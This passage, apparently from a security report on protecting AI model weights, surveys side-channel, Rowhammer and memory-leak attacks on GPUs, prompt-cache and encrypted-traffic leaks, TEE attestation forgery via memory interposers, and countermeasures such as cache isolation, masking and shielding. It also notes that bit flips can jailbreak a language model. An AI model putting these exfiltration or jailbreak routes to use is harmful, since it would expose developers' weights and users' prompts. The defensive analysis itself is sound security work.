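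None of these timing attacks recovers weights, and *CloakLM* (2026) considers attacks through shared connections "substantially weaker" than weight recovery because they reveal only coarse properties such as a model's size. They could still help a thief who has already broken in to get data out unnoticed. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits a second between two cooperating programs. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes 13 seconds and a terabyte over 12,000 years. NVBleed's fastest covert channel carried about 70,600 bits a second, or 32 megabytes an hour. That is about 80 times the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND gave as an example for protected servers, and a meter on the network connection would not register it. A terabyte would still take more than three and a half years, or about four months after tenfold compression. The thief would also need a program on the neighbouring GPU and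 a way to send the data on from there.

### Prompts in a shared cache

When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the provider can reuse them and start answering sooner. An attacker can therefore send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure how long the first token of the answer takes to arrive. A quick response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

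In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 API providers for prompt caching by comparing response times for prompts likely to match a cached one with those for random prompts. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), they report finding it at eight. They add that the timing can reveal something about a model's architecture, because this kind of reuse works only if the model's results for the first words do not depend on the words that follow, which rules out some designs. This reveals little about the model, and the main concern is that timing could reveal what customers have typed.

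Providers can prevent the leak by giving each customer a separate cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how to do this within existing software. Serving systems divide prompts into blocks and compute an identifier for each block that also depends on all earlier blocks. If the system mixes a different secret value into each customer's first identifier, two customers' prompts never match. The system must then process a common opening, such as a long set of standard instructions, separately for each customer. The paper states that its method does not address weight extraction. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation. A gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes on many people's requests under shared credentials, may defeat this separation because all its users can look like one customer to the provider.

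The alternative is to keep the shared cache and hide the difference in speed. If a server delays only the first token, the model keeps generating, and the next few tokens come out in a burst that reveals the delay. *Mirage* (2026) therefore shifts the timing of the whole answer. It also pads to the 97th percentile of the time an uncached prompt takes, because padding to the average, or imitating the usual spread of times, leaves differences among the slowest answers that an attacker can exploit. To limit the slowdown, it delays only requests that look like probing.

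### Topics in encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network needs no account at all. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a message but preserves its length:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the sizes of the encrypted packets follow the lengths of the words. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of the answers.

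McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, asked the simpler question of whether an observer can recognise the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets and tested them on versions of the question not used in training. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent if a classifier finds every money-laundering question without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the models, between 82 and 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models and as low as 71 per cent for one of Amazon's.

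McDonald and Bar Or project that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer of those same 17 models could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. The sample is too small to support that. Even with no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could be about one in 4,000, and false alarms would then outnumber correct identifications by more than ten to one. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. A real observer, however, could collect more training data and follow the same person over many conversations.

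The researchers tried three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. Adding random text to each packet lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, sending tokens in batches of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3. Fake packets double or triple the traffic, while batching makes the text appear in jumps. Batches of five removed most of the risk for most other models they tested. They notified providers in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October. Other providers declined or never replied.

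A successor, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), uses encrypted traffic to identify which model is answering, with 93.2 per cent accuracy. Rewording the prompts reduced this to 69.5 per cent. Because packet sizes, pauses and bursts all carry related information, the paper concludes that a defence has to reshape the whole flow of traffic. None of this matters for protecting a developer's weights, because the traffic depends on the model's answers, which the customer receives anyway.

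### Memory that nobody cleared

GPUs have a small local memory in which a program keeps the numbers it is working on. On chips affected by LeftoverLocals, the January 2024 flaw that RAND cited, nothing erased this memory when a program finished, so the next program could read what remained. The flaw is often listed as a side channel, although it involves no inference from timing or power. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) tested for it with two programs. One wrote recognisable values into local memory, and the other looked for them without writing anything first. The same method let an attacker listen to another user's conversation with a language model. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks from several types of memory on Nvidia GPUs.

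The flaw gives an attacker the data itself, so it threatens the secrecy of anything that passes through local memory, which may include pieces of the weights. To steal the weights, the attacker would have to collect a great many pieces and work out where each belongs. The flaw cannot be used to change another program's data. It is simpler to fix than timing leaks, because the memory can be erased before another program uses it, though this takes a little time whenever the GPU switches programs.

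### Flipped bits

Rowhammer is a fault attack. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program opens the same row repeatedly and very quickly, charge leaks from the rows beside it, and some of their bits can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The program doesn't have to access those rows, which may belong to someone else. Researchers have known of the effect in ordinary computer memory for over a decade, and *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it in the memory of a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000.

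That first attack flipped eight bits. The researchers used such flips to damage the weights of models on the same GPU, making the models less accurate. Nvidia responded by advising users to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. On these cards, ECC adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one wrong bit in each group and detect two, but it may mistake three wrong bits for a single error and change a bit that was correct. ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out cards of this type with ECC switched off by default.

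GPUBreach, an attack by Lin, Yan and colleagues, targets a GPU's page tables, which record what part of the memory each program may use. The attacker arranges for one of its own page-table entries to lie on a vulnerable row of memory, then flips a bit so that the entry points to another page table. The attacker can then edit its own permissions and read or change everything in the GPU's memory. In tests, the researchers stole secret keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts and copied weights from a running language-model server. To prepare for the key theft, they scanned about 47 gigabytes, nearly all of the card's memory, in under five minutes. Reading weights from a GPU's emissions is far slower. The researchers informed Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its notice. Google paid them $600.

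GPUBreach works only with ECC off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that condition by hammering the important rows harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection.

| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte on the A6000, with ECC off | ECC during the main attack | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Less accurate models |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | Access to all GPU memory, then control of the whole computer |
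| GPUThor | About 114,000 | On | Repeated crashes, and control of the whole computer |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which stopped the GPU until someone reset it. Some errors could also be used for a break-in. Finding suitable bits took four days, and gaining access to the memory then took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this break-in on four types of card, but Lin, Qu and colleagues demonstrated it only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three and could not switch on ECC on them. They informed Nvidia and the large cloud companies in April 2026. Nvidia issued a notice on 21 August, and the researchers plan to publish their code in November.

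These attacks threaten the integrity of weights as well as their secrecy. A developer can detect altered weights by checking them against a known copy, but an attacker with GPUBreach's access can instead change the code that uses them. The GPUBreach researchers altered a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library and cut the accuracy of five image models from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, with little effect on speed. An attacker can also target a particular behaviour. Lin, Qu and colleagues cite work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) in which 25 or fewer well-chosen bit flips were enough to jailbreak a language model, making it ignore its safety training.

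So far, researchers have flipped bits only on cards with GDDR6 memory. Frontier models mostly run on data-centre accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped any bits in the HBM they were tested on. This is only partly reassuring, because the number of flips on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year without any change to the card, and Nvidia has stated that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including data-centre ones. Stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row opens, would address the cause, but nobody has established how much overhead either would add on a GPU. A simpler step is to change Nvidia's driver so that page tables never lie beside a program's own data.

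### What separating customers achieves

A dedicated machine stops other customers from timing the hardware, reading data left in memory or hammering the memory to flip bits. The customer renting it has to pay for the whole machine even when part of it is idle. For a frontier developer this may cost little extra, because its models already fill many accelerators.

Partitioning a shared machine is cheaper but less certain to stop leaks. In Song and colleagues' experiments, placing two customers on separate memory controllers reduced the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one, but an operator can do this only if the server has more than one controller and the jobs fit. If customers must share a controller, a program can constantly access 256 mebibytes of main memory to hide how much it really needs. This left the attacker no better off than guessing, but it slows the program by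 an amount the researchers did not measure. Virtual machines alone did not stop NVBleed's attack through counters. Nvidia can also split one data-centre GPU into several isolated parts, but Lin, Yan and colleagues say it is unknown whether GPUBreach would work on a GPU split this way or under confidential computing.

Rowhammer deserves the most attention for weight theft, followed by uncleared memory, because both can expose the contents of a GPU. Contention between programs can help a thief identify a model's architecture or smuggle out a key. Cache timing and packet sizes mainly threaten users' privacy, and a dedicated machine prevents neither leak because the affected users are all customers of the same service.

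Dedicated machines also leave a model exposed to the developer's own staff. GPUThor assumes a single-tenant machine and an attacker who can run ordinary programs on it but has no administrator rights. Many researchers at an AI company fit that description. If their experiments share accelerators with a protected model, a rule against opening the weight files protects the weights only if the GPU keeps the experiments' memory separate from the model's.

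## Encrypting weights while they are in use

A dedicated machine keeps other customers away from a model, but its administrators can still read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to keep them out too. It confines the unencrypted weights to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware closes off from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. This works fairly well against software attacks, but in 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open the server may get past it with less than $1,000 of equipment.

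### From an encrypted file to a running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for running a model this way. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes Claude, names weight security as one of its two main reasons for working on the technique. The paper rules out methods for calculating directly with encrypted numbers as too immature for large models. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and the design is meant to control where that happens.

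The developer encrypts the finished weights and can keep the file in ordinary cloud storage. The developer gives the key to a key service, which uses it only for requests that meet the service's rules. The server that will run the model starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor encrypts everything this virtual machine writes to main memory. As the software loads, the hardware computes hashes of it, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code.

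At this point the virtual machine contains no secrets. Its program can only load and run a model, and all parties may inspect its code. The program fetches the encrypted weights and creates a new public and private key. The hardware then signs an attestation, a statement containing the fingerprints and the public key, and the program sends it to the key service. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match those of the approved program, the service uses the public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, and sends the result back. An eavesdropper who copies the attestation and resubmits it cannot read the reply, because only the virtual machine has the private key needed to decrypt it.

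The accelerator needs an attestation too. Nvidia publishes few details of how this works on its H100, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, open parts of Nvidia's drivers and their own experiments. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives another key from this one and the fingerprints of its firmware (its built-in software), and uses the derived key to sign a report with 64 measurements. A program in the protected virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. If all the checks succeed, the user can let the GPU start work.

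The virtual machine now decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a buffer that both can access. The GPU copies the encrypted weights and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, while the server's main processor passes on data it cannot read. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's GPUs instead depend on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and an attacker who takes over that virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Breaking the protection on either chip is therefore enough to expose the weights.

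### Who is shut out

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the usually combined roles of running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. A cloud company can run the machine without seeing the data, but the customer has to trust the chip makers instead. Several other people also still have a way to access the weights.

| Person or organisation | Access to the weights |
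|---|---|
| Cloud administrator working through software | None, unless the protected system has a flaw |
| Another customer on the same machine | None, with the same exception |
| Staff who can read the stored files | Encrypted copy only |
| Whoever writes, builds or approves the protected program | Possible, by adding code that gives the weights away |
| Whoever can change the key service's rules | Possible, by allowing another program to decrypt |
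| Intel, AMD or Nvidia | Possible, through altered firmware or false certificates |
| Someone who can open the server | Often possible, through the connection between processor and memory |

The exception for flaws matters in practice. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies, published between 2022 and 2026, that found weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. Chip makers can fix many such flaws with updates, but customers have to install the updates promptly. Confidential computing also doesn't guarantee that a service stays available, so an administrator can switch the machine off at any time.

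Attestation identifies the program that is running but cannot show that the program is safe. If an approved program contains a hidden function that sends out the weights, the key service will still release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source code and check that their results are identical. Otherwise, whoever controls the build computer could add code that no auditor has seen.

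Attackers can also exploit old versions of the program. If the developer replaces a version because of a security flaw but forgets to withdraw its permission to decrypt, an attacker can start that version, which still passes every check, and use the flaw to take it over.

Someone who controls the key service can decrypt the weights even if no part of the TEE fails. In one example from the design, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights, and edits the key service's rules to let themselves decrypt them. An employee with the same account could do the same. A developer can require several people to approve such changes, or move the key service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the second, although they warn that it is hard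 to build with some current technology.

The design covers only running a finished model. Training outside a TEE leaves unencrypted copies of the weights, which researchers may be able to access. The developer can destroy these copies after encrypting the weights, or train the model inside a TEE as well.

Most commercial services so far aim to protect customers' prompts and answers rather than model weights. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes a service that hides both from the company operating the servers. The same technology can protect weights, but a promise to hide prompts is not enough to show that a service also protects weights.

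### What Nvidia encrypts

Hopper was Nvidia's first GPU generation with a TEE (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, 2024). The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption between GPUs.

| Location of the weights | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's arithmetic units | Readable | Readable |
| The GPU's own memory | Readable, but closed to outside access | Sources disagree |
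| Connection between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connections between GPUs | Readable | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory or only blocks access to it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) both say the memory is encrypted. Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) says that a barrier blocks access and that the memory is not encrypted. It cites Gu and colleagues, who experimented only with a Hopper chip. In Yin and Wang's own test on a B300, memory access ran at 91 per cent of its normal speed. That is consistent with unencrypted memory but does not prove it, since a fast encryption circuit might slow access no more than that.

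The answer matters less than it may seem, because the GPU's memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip. Gu and colleagues place attacks that open the package outside the threat model because they are difficult and would probably destroy the hardware. An intelligence agency with a good laboratory might still attempt one.

The connections between GPUs are easier to reach, and a frontier model sends data over them constantly. Nvidia left them unencrypted on Hopper to preserve speed. A cloud company can give one customer a whole group of connected GPUs, which keeps other customers away but would not stop someone who taps the connections. Blackwell encrypts this traffic and lets several customers share a group of eight GPUs. However, the software that sets up the routes between the GPUs runs on the cloud company's side, and Yin and Wang point out that attestation does not cover it. Encryption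 should limit what a misdirected message reveals, but customers have to trust that the routing is correct. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave connections between accelerators out of their design, which is a substantial gap for models that do not fit on one chip.

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of transfer between the processor and an H100. They found that the contents of commands were encrypted, but much of the accompanying information, such as which command was next in line, was not. An attacker who controls the host computer could watch this activity and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop commands. The time taken by large transfers could reveal their size. The signals confirming that memory had been erased were also unprotected, so an attacker might falsify them. The team also scanned the GPU's control registers, the settings that outside software normally uses to manage it. Confidential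 mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not documented all of those.

None of this gave the researchers access to weights, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. But weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and Gu and colleagues could only rate the security of that path as unknown because the relevant parts are closed-source. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the processor, they counted 8.44 gibibytes passing through the decryption routine. This is some indirect evidence that bulk data leaves the GPU encrypted.

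Confidential mode also switches off Nvidia's profiling tools and restricts precise timers on the GPU, which should hinder some timing attacks on shared hardware. It doesn't protect against attacks that measure power use or electromagnetic signals, because the GPU still computes with unencrypted weights.

### What the protection costs

Calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8 per cent of their normal rate. Data transfers between the processor and the GPU slowed much more, from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second on the B300 and from 55 to 10 on a Hopper H200. Newer GPUs do everything else faster, so these transfers take up a larger share of the time.

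Estimates of the overall cost differ widely:

| Task on Blackwell | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts on four B200s, tuned software | About 1.5 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering prompts on eight B200s, tuned software | About 3 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering prompts on one B200, standard software | 34 to 39 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering prompts on B300s | 13 to 27 per cent | Yin and Wang |
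| Training on eight B200s | 10 to 13 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |

Software accounts for most of this range. To produce each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands, and each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test with vLLM, each step used about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to the normal 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Standard software also saves time by moving data while the GPU calculates, but confidential mode forces it to wait. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed on one task by switching off a single scheduling option. With a better loading program, they also cut the loading time for a model with 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4.

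Tuning helps less with training, where the GPUs constantly exchange data. Encrypting their connections reduced the available speed by 10 to 18 per cent in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests.

Both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Neither study measured traffic between servers, which the largest models also need. Within one server, though, the measurements suggest that a frontier developer with good engineers could protect a running model while losing a few per cent of capacity, so speed no longer looks like a strong reason not to.

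### Reading encrypted memory from outside

Data pass between the server's main processor and its separate memory modules over exposed connections. Encryption is meant to make the data useless to anyone who intercepts them. Three attacks published in 2025 got around this encryption with an interposer, a device placed between the processor and memory.

According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap both targeted SGX, Intel's technology for protecting individual programs, on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. The third attack, also called TEE.fail, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It extended WireTap to DDR5, a newer type of memory, and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies behind protected virtual machines. Nvidia's confidential mode depends on these virtual machines.

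WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that the same value can produce the same ciphertext each time, so they do not need to break the encryption algorithm. If some data have only a few possible values, an observer can build a dictionary that links each ciphertext to the value it encrypts. AMD had already added a feature called ciphertext hiding to stop software from reading encrypted memory, but it did not stop a device attached to the hardware from doing so.

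The attack requires physical access to the server, SecurityWeek reports. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier estimates for such a setup were around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers obtained cryptographic keys from both Intel's and AMD's protected environments. In some cases these included the secret keys that sign attestations, taken from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

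Patterns in encrypted memory may also reveal weights directly. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, the 2024 attack HyperTheft extracted model weights this way. But an attacker who can obtain keys has little reason to collect weights one by one.

### What a forged attestation is worth

Someone who has stolen an attestation key can sign a false statement that a machine is protected. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel statement with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They tried their forgeries on test installations of two blockchain systems.

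The same forgery defeats Nvidia's protection, even though Nvidia's keys remain secret. The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and has the right firmware, but it cannot show that the virtual machine controlling the GPU is protected, because that assurance comes from the Intel or AMD processor. An attacker with a forged statement can present an ordinary virtual machine as a protected one. The key service then releases the key, and the attacker reads the weights before they reach the GPU. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying that attackers could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections".

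A key for the encrypted file gives a thief every weight exactly, along with the architecture if the developer encrypted both together. This is far more than the thief would get by measuring a chip's emissions, which is slow and leaves some of the weights wrong. Asad and Grunseid put the decryption speed of one processor core at about 13.9 gigabytes a second, enough to decrypt a terabyte in 72 seconds.

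The attacker may not have to go near the developer's servers. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker could use an attestation key taken from a machine they bought. One stolen key could also unlock several models until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key. Confidential computing can increase this risk because it encourages developers to keep the encrypted weights in less secure storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design explicitly allows this, on the assumption that nobody can decrypt the weights without the key. Their paper lists forged attestations as a risk, but it appeared in June 2025, some months before TEE.fail showed how cheaply someone could produce them.

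A thief who forges an attestation statement still needs the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service. A developer can keep the service offline except when a model has to load, and can check its logs for unexpected requests. These precautions make a theft harder to carry out unnoticed, but they do not make the attestation trustworthy again.

### Should a TEE withstand physical attacks?

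Intel and AMD do not regard these results as failures of their products. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. One argument for this position is that a software flaw can expose thousands of servers to a remote attacker, whereas an interposer requires physical access, which data centres restrict with locks and guards.

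Many customers adopt confidential computing because they don't want to depend on the people with physical access to the servers. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's page about the attack, describes TEEs as promising privacy and integrity to users who upload data to servers they do not control. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, wants to make access by a platform's owner or operator "not an economically or logically viable attack". A cloud company's technician works for the operator and has a legitimate reason to open servers. The $1,000 of equipment is also cheap compared with training a frontier model.

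The vendors' argument is weaker for attestation keys than for other data, because guards can protect only the servers in their own building, and a key taken from a server elsewhere may be just as useful to an attacker. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, require a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current processors do not provide this, so a developer aiming for those levels has to add it by other means.

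The most immediate remedy is to guard the hardware physically. A developer with its own data centre can restrict who may open a server and use equipment that detects tampering. A developer that rents from a cloud company has to rely on that company's controls, and so loses part of the independence that confidential computing was meant to provide.

An attestation shows what a processor is, but not where it is. The key service can check location by accepting only registered processors in known buildings, and only requests that arrive over those buildings' networks. Keys taken from a server that an attacker keeps elsewhere would then be useless. The check would not stop a technician who takes a key from a registered server and uses it from inside the building.

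Stronger memory encryption would address the cause by mixing a changing value into every write. The same data would then produce a different ciphertext each time, and a dictionary would no longer work. The processor would have to store and check these values, which takes memory and time. This change would also require new hardware because, according to the forum post, Intel cannot repair the existing encryption engine through an update.

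A planned improvement called Trusted I/O would let the GPU read a protected virtual machine's memory directly, with hardware encrypting the connection between them. Gu and colleagues report that the first software support reached Linux in February 2026. Trusted I/O could remove much of the delay that Yin and Wang measured. The weights would still pass through the main processor's memory under the same encryption that TEE.fail defeated, so Trusted I/O would not repair that weakness.

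For weights, letting only the accelerator decrypt them looks more promising. The decrypted weights would never enter the server's main memory, and the key service would rely on the accelerator's attestation instead of the processor's. An interposer on the memory modules would capture only data that the processor itself cannot read, so a thief would have to get into the GPU's sealed package or steal its attestation key. Nvidia would have to change its design, and customers would have to trust Nvidia even more.

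## Defences in chips and buildings

Even if only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, it computes with the decrypted values, and its power use and emissions depend on them. Engineers can weaken this side channel by making the signal independent of the weights, making it noisier, or keeping observers away. The first two methods mostly change the chip or its software, and the third mostly changes the building. With today's accelerators, a developer has far more control over the building than over the chip.

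### Splitting weights into random shares

Masking makes the signal independent of the secret. A masked chip never handles a weight w as a single number but splits it into two shares:

w = r + (w − r)

The chip picks a new random r for every computation and uses arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so each share on its own is equally likely to have any value. With 8-bit numbers, which wrap round at 256, a weight of 3 might be split into 200 and 59 in one run and 17 and 242 in the next.

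To multiply the weight by an input of 5, the chip multiplies each share separately. The first share gives 200 × 5 = 1,000, which wraps round to 232, and the second gives 59 × 5 = 295, which wraps round to 39. Their sum, 271, wraps round to 15, the same as 3 × 5. An attacker who compares guesses at the weight with the power drawn during either multiplication finds no correlation, because the chip was multiplying a random number. Adding the two results would reveal the product, so the chip keeps them apart and passes both to the next step.

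This works well for weighted sums, but neural networks also contain nonlinear steps. One of the most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the two shares of a result are 7 and −10. The result is −3, so ReLU should give 0, but applying it to each share gives 7 and 0, which add up to 7. The chip needs the sign of the total, but adding the shares would reveal the secret, so it has to compute the sign with a circuit in which every bit is also split into two shares. An AND of two bits then takes four ANDs, one for each pair of shares, and fresh random bits to hide the intermediate results. Language models also use functions with exponentials and divisions, which are harder still to mask.

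Floating-point numbers cause another problem because rounding removes part of w from the second share when r is much larger than w. Adding the shares then no longer gives the exact weight, so a developer would normally have to convert the model to integers first.

Researchers have built masked hardware only for small networks. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes two designs for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The first, by Dubey and colleagues, masked both the sums and ReLU. It stopped the basic form of power analysis but took significantly more time and circuit area. The second used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value, throughout the network. Compared with earlier masked designs, it was about as fast and needed 34.2 per cent fewer flip-flops (one-bit stores) and 42.6 per cent fewer lookup tables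 (logic blocks). Masking still takes more resources than leaving the network unprotected.

Tests of the second design with up to 1 million traces found no first-order leakage, the kind an attacker could use by studying one moment at a time. An attacker who combines the signals from both shares can still recover the weight, though this takes many more traces. Physical effects can also undermine a scheme that is correct in theory. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) cites work by Mehta and colleagues on power leakage that heat causes in masked neural networks.

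*Double Strike* (2026) lists a masked accelerator presented at a chip design conference in 2022, but no maker of data-centre accelerators is known to have adopted masking. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) explains that masking needs custom circuits, so an update could not add it to existing chips. IAPS considers today's AI hardware "likely poorly defended" against side channels and hard for independent researchers to study because its designs are secret.

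Masking every weight of a large language model would at least double the number of multiplications and the amount of weight data that the chip reads from memory. By comparison, confidential computing slows a well-tuned server by a few per cent. A chip maker could instead mask only the small AES circuit that decrypts the weights, because an attacker can extract the key more easily than the weights themselves. The multiplications would still leak information about the weights.

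### Noise, shuffling and spare copies

Adding noise to the signal only makes an attack take longer. Averaging 100 traces reduces random noise to a tenth, so an attacker with enough time can remove much of what a noise generator adds. The delay may be enough to protect against someone who has an hour beside a server, but it is much less effective against an employee who can leave a sensor in place for months.

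Shuffling performs the multiplications in a different random order each time, so the attacker does not know which weight is in use at a given moment. The chip can leak this order too, and *Make Shuffling Great Again* proposes a shuffling algorithm designed to resist this. Kurian and colleagues point out that these methods assume a processor that does calculations one by one, which GPUs and TPUs (Google's accelerators) do not. A related method, by Breier and colleagues, obscures the timing of nonlinear steps on a microcontroller. It increased the running time of one large layer by 2.8 to 11 per cent, depending on how many neurons the method covered.

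Noise can also hide the patterns in memory traffic that reveal a model's architecture. *NeuroPlug* (2024) adds circuits that disguise this traffic. They add 1.58 square millimetres to a 5.5-square-millimetre accelerator, or about 29 per cent, and draw 130 milliwatts.

Kurian and colleagues found a way to protect Google's small Edge TPU chip without changing its hardware. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same function, and pick one version of each layer at random for every run. With two versions of each of 20 layers, there are over a million possible combinations. They train for both accurate answers and differences between the versions' weights, because similar weights would produce similar signals.

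To test the defence, the researchers compared traces recorded with one fixed input and traces recorded with random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

Here μ is the average signal, σ² is its variance and N is the number of traces. The letters f and r refer to the fixed input and the random inputs. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. Switching between versions increases the variance, which lowers t. In the strongest configuration, t stayed below 4.5 for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent.

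That result holds only for the number of traces recorded, because recording four times as many would double t. In image networks, the Edge TPU also cannot skip the unused versions of a convolutional layer, so it computes all of them in random order and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. All the weights therefore pass through the chip in every run. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions, which is acceptable for a camera but would be very expensive for a model that already fills many accelerators.

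*Double Strike* reports breaking a lower-overhead defence that randomly skips some of a network's less important calculations. RAND's 2024 study of weight security recommends noise injection and time delays only at SL5, as part of a much larger set of measures.

### Signals that leave the building

Compromising emanations are signals that leave equipment or a building and carry information about the data inside. In 1985, Wim van Eck publicly showed that someone in a van outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Intelligence agencies already knew about the problem, and the US National Security Agency's codename for it, TEMPEST, has become the usual name for the defences.

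In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, surveys the ways data could get out of an AI data centre. These include radio waves, sound in air, metal or cooling water, electrical signals in power lines and pipes, and hidden optical fibres. The survey is about treaty inspections, in which the data centre's operator may be deliberately smuggling data past the inspectors, so its data rates are for equipment that is transmitting on purpose. In one experiment, software made ordinary memory chips send 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete. A spy who only listens to a model running normally would get far less, but metal walls and filters weaken both deliberate and accidental signals.

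The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most that a channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B the range of frequencies in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. Shielding reduces S, and a jammer increases N. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to about 1,000 bits per second, a defender must make the signal more than a million times weaker than the noise.

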